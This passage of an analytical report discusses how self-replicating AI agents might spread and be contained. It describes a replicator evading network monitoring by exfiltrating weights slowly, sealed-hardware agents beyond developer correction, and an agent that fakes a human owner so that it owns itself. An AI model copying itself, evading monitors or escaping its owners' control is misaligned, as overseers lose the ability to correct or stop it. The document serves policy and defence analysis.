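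More capable devices would also be more attractive targets. TechRadar points to security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with chips built to run small AI models. A replicator's copies could run much faster on these chips than on a television box. An update also can't help when an attacker tricks the owner into opening the device, which TechRadar suggests an AI agent might eventually do.

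### Network defenders

Internet providers and companies' security teams can see how much data a device sends and where, even if the data is encrypted. A television box often downloads several gigabytes to play a film but rarely has a reason to upload that much, so a copy of an agent sending its weights from the box would stand out. An internet provider could warn the owner or block the box without disconnecting the whole household.

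A replicator could avoid notice by most defenders if it sent its weights slowly. Sending a compressed 4.5 GB model over 30 days takes 150 MB a day, about as much as a few minutes of high-definition video. But if each agent makes one copy at a time and takes at least 30 days to make it, agents must last more than 43 days on average for the population to grow. If they last only 30 days on average, each makes fewer than 0.6 copies on average (R < 0.6). Defenders can therefore contain a replicator they never detect if they force it to spread slowly enough and owners or updates remove its copies at the usual rate.

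An agent that copies only its files avoids this problem. The receiving machine would contact a model provider regularly, but so do millions of ordinary machines. Network defenders are therefore most useful against copies that carry their own weights, while model providers are most useful against copies that rely on the providers' models. Neither has much chance of finding an agent that installs an open model from a public library on a machine rented from an unhelpful host. The main hope of stopping that agent is to make the host expensive to rent from or persuade a court to close it.

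### Agents in sealed hardware

Some developers deliberately give up control of their agents. The preprint *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on interviews with people who build agents that combine language models, blockchains and trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of processors that Spore.fun also used. One participant described an agent that registers for services and posts by itself, and whose developer has no access to its email or Twitter account.

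There are legitimate reasons for this. If the agent manages other people's money, its customers don't have to trust the developer not to steal the money or change the rules. But the developer also can't correct the agent if something goes wrong, unless the design includes a way to update it. The participant who built the sealed agent said that its key management system could give the power to update it to one keyholder, to several who must agree, or to a vote on the blockchain. Requiring several keyholders to agree would better protect customers from a dishonest developer, and the keyholders could still stop a dangerous agent.

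Sealed hardware protects an agent from inspection more than from shutdown. A host can't read the agent's memory or sign with its keys, but it can turn off the power. The agent can then restart elsewhere only if its keys and files are also stored there or can be retrieved from another location. If the keys have never left one processor, they are lost with it. A backup service for the keys would solve this problem, but the company running it could also refuse to serve the agent.

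The chip's maker also has some influence. Outsiders confirm that an agent runs in sealed hardware by checking a certificate that traces back to the maker. If the maker revoked its approval, the agent could keep running, but customers who relied on the seal would no longer have a reason to trust the agent. Revoking approval for a whole type of chip would harm every honest user, so the maker would need a way to revoke it for a single machine.

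Other participants doubted that today's agents are as independent as the term "self-sovereign" suggests. One noted that the AI models aren't on the blockchain and that the agents act largely on centralised platforms. Another said that most would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to a model. That was a reasonable description in 2025, but it depends on how capable open models are. An agent that can run a good enough model in sealed hardware no longer needs someone else to give it access to one, though it still needs data feeds.

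The parts of an agent that run as smart contracts on a blockchain are the hardest to stop. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Halting that one contract in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire network. People are unlikely to agree to such a change for every harmful agent. However, current language models are far too large to run as smart contracts, so an agent's reasoning still has to happen on somebody's machine.

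### Agents that outlive their owners

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, published in August 2026, considers an owner who dies, loses the keys or belongs to an online organisation that stops functioning. A dead keyholder looks the same on the blockchain as a sleeping one, so the agent keeps trading and paying its bills. Nobody checks its behaviour any more, and changes that bring in money are likely to last. Hu and Fangting call such an agent feral, like a domestic animal whose descendants live in the wild.

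They also point out that an on-chain agent stops when it runs out of money, but anyone who sends money to its wallet can restart it, perhaps decades later. The earlier growth calculations rest on the assumption that a removed copy never returns, so they would be too optimistic for agents like this. But only data on the blockchain reliably survives. A host that deletes the files of customers who stop paying could destroy the agent's memory and any weights stored with that host.

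Hu and Fangting's answer is fictional. They wrote an Ethereum standard dated 2035 under which every on-chain agent must have a human owner and a designated heir. It would work as follows:

1. A registry records the owner's death.
2. The heir has a limited time to claim the agent.
3. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner.
4. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs.

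The two researchers then attacked their own design, with language models helping to play both attacker and defender. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agent. Somebody with a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the income. Worst of all, an heir who would automatically inherit a valuable agent could have a reason to kill its owner.

They answered these attacks with several independent witnesses who risk a deposit, a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and a delay before ownership of the agent is transferred. In the last attack, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, uses their credentials to create a fake human owner, and names that owner as its heir. The registry then shows a properly owned agent, although the agent now owns itself.

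This exercise can't show how likely any of these attacks is, because the researchers chose the moves. But the last attack reveals a weakness in any registry that requires a responsible person, including the real ones. The registry can check that a name belongs to a human, but it can't easily check that this human controls the agent.

The fictional standard is also voluntary, because a developer can leave it out. Hu and Fangting therefore compare later control of feral agents to quarantine rather than eradication. They suggest that bounties could reward people who recapture an ownerless agent and become its owner. This might work for an agent with a full wallet and a known weakness. Few people would want to capture one with debts or legal claims against it, unless the bounty more than covered them.

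### Who answers for an agent's offspring

Courts already hold people and companies responsible for software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Qu and colleagues describe a similar 2025 ruling in Florida, where a judge allowed a product liability case against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide.

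Offspring make the question harder because they can differ from the agent that a company released. Blycha and colleagues argue that unpredictability is no defence, because the legal systems they discuss require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. By this reasoning, a company that releases an agent able to reproduce could be liable for fraud by the agent's grandchild if fraud by such agents was a foreseeable risk. European product liability rules similarly require courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release when they decide whether it is defective.

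A company's responsibility for its agent's offspring should probably weaken if other people change them. Suppose company A releases an agent that makes a child, and company B buys the child, removes its spending limit and uses it to deceive customers. Company B made the decision that led to the harm. If the child had lost the limit through an ordinary copying error, the case against company A would be stronger, since it could have tested for such errors. A lineage record with a history of changes would help a court tell the two cases apart.

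Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the person who deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without carelessness. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside the agent. But owners would need a way to limit and insure the risk, and an insurer can't easily price a policy without knowing how many offspring an agent will have. A cap on the family's size and spending would make the largest possible loss easier to estimate.

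Qu and colleagues consider giving an agent a limited legal identity, somewhat like a company's. A victim could sue the agent, a court could fine it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. But developers could use the agent to avoid liability themselves and leave it with too little money to pay. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer rules that let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, while people who enable or profit from its deployment remain liable for whatever those funds don't cover.

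Making suppliers liable for the damage agents cause could lead more of them to refuse service. Suppose a host earns 12 dollars a day from an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance each day of causing 50,000 dollars of damage. The expected damage is 50 dollars a day, so a host that had to pay for it would lose money by keeping the agent. The host would also have a reason to refuse harmless agents it couldn't tell apart from this one. Making hosts liable only after a credible warning would reduce that problem but give new agents some time to spread.

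Courts may soon say more about AI developers' duties. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued over OpenAI's safeguards on 16 November 2026, after incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Because the case concerns a known company, it is unlikely to settle who pays for damage by a replicator that nobody admits to releasing.

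### Registration as a legal condition

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. Machine-readable legal documents would state what the agent may do, and software would check them when the agent acts, using the law in force at that moment. Withdrawing an agent's authority would serve as a legal kill switch.

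The proposal's definition of an AI agent includes agents created by other agents, even exact copies, so a replica would need someone to answer for it just as its parent does. A registry could also refuse new entries once a family reached a certain size or number of generations, but this would limit only parents that try to register their copies. COAI Research's prototype has such a limit on generations.

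AULA is meant to address this by giving businesses reasons to reject unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and they discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They warn that unregistered agents able to replicate are likely to contribute to broad economic instability if governments don't adopt such controls quickly enough. AULA still depends on suppliers recognising agents that pose as human customers, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits.

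Registration also has to be easy enough for honest developers. If it takes a month and costs 500 dollars, a small developer who needs a helper agent for one afternoon won't bother. Suppliers would then either lose an honest customer or ignore the rule. Short-lived helpers might share their parent's registration if they use the parent's budget and stop when the parent stops. Only offspring that can run independently would then need to register separately.

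### European law and the developers' own rules

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the systemic risks that deserve attention, but recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties by themselves. The Act's binding rules require developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The rules don't ban self-replication or require anyone to record an agent's offspring.

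The rules may also miss the smallest replicators. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the kind of capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 9 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about

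$$6 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{24}$$

calculations, about a fifth of the threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models too, but it would have to recognise the danger first. A threshold based on training effort is poorly suited to a threat that becomes more serious as small models improve.

Leading developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules over time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. A revision in October 2024 replaced this with a checkpoint that would prompt further evaluation. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, three months before Palisade published its replication tests, and dropped self-replication as a threshold, according to the website Live in the Future. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework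 of April 2025 listed autonomous replication as a subject for research but set no capability threshold for it.

One argument for this change is that replication alone may do little harm, and a company may learn more about the danger by testing hacking and other abilities that a harmful replicator would need. But such tests could miss a model that is only moderately good at hacking and very good at keeping copies running. A separate replication test also costs little compared with training a leading model, so it seems worth keeping even if the result doesn't automatically trigger new safeguards.

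Restoring the old thresholds would have a limited effect on unregistered agents, because a company's framework governs only the models it develops, and anyone can download an open model and use it to build a replicator. Anthropic could refuse to release a new Claude model that replicated too well, but this would not remove existing copies of Qwen from the internet. Only hosts, payment companies, device makers and network defenders can still apply controls to models that are already public.
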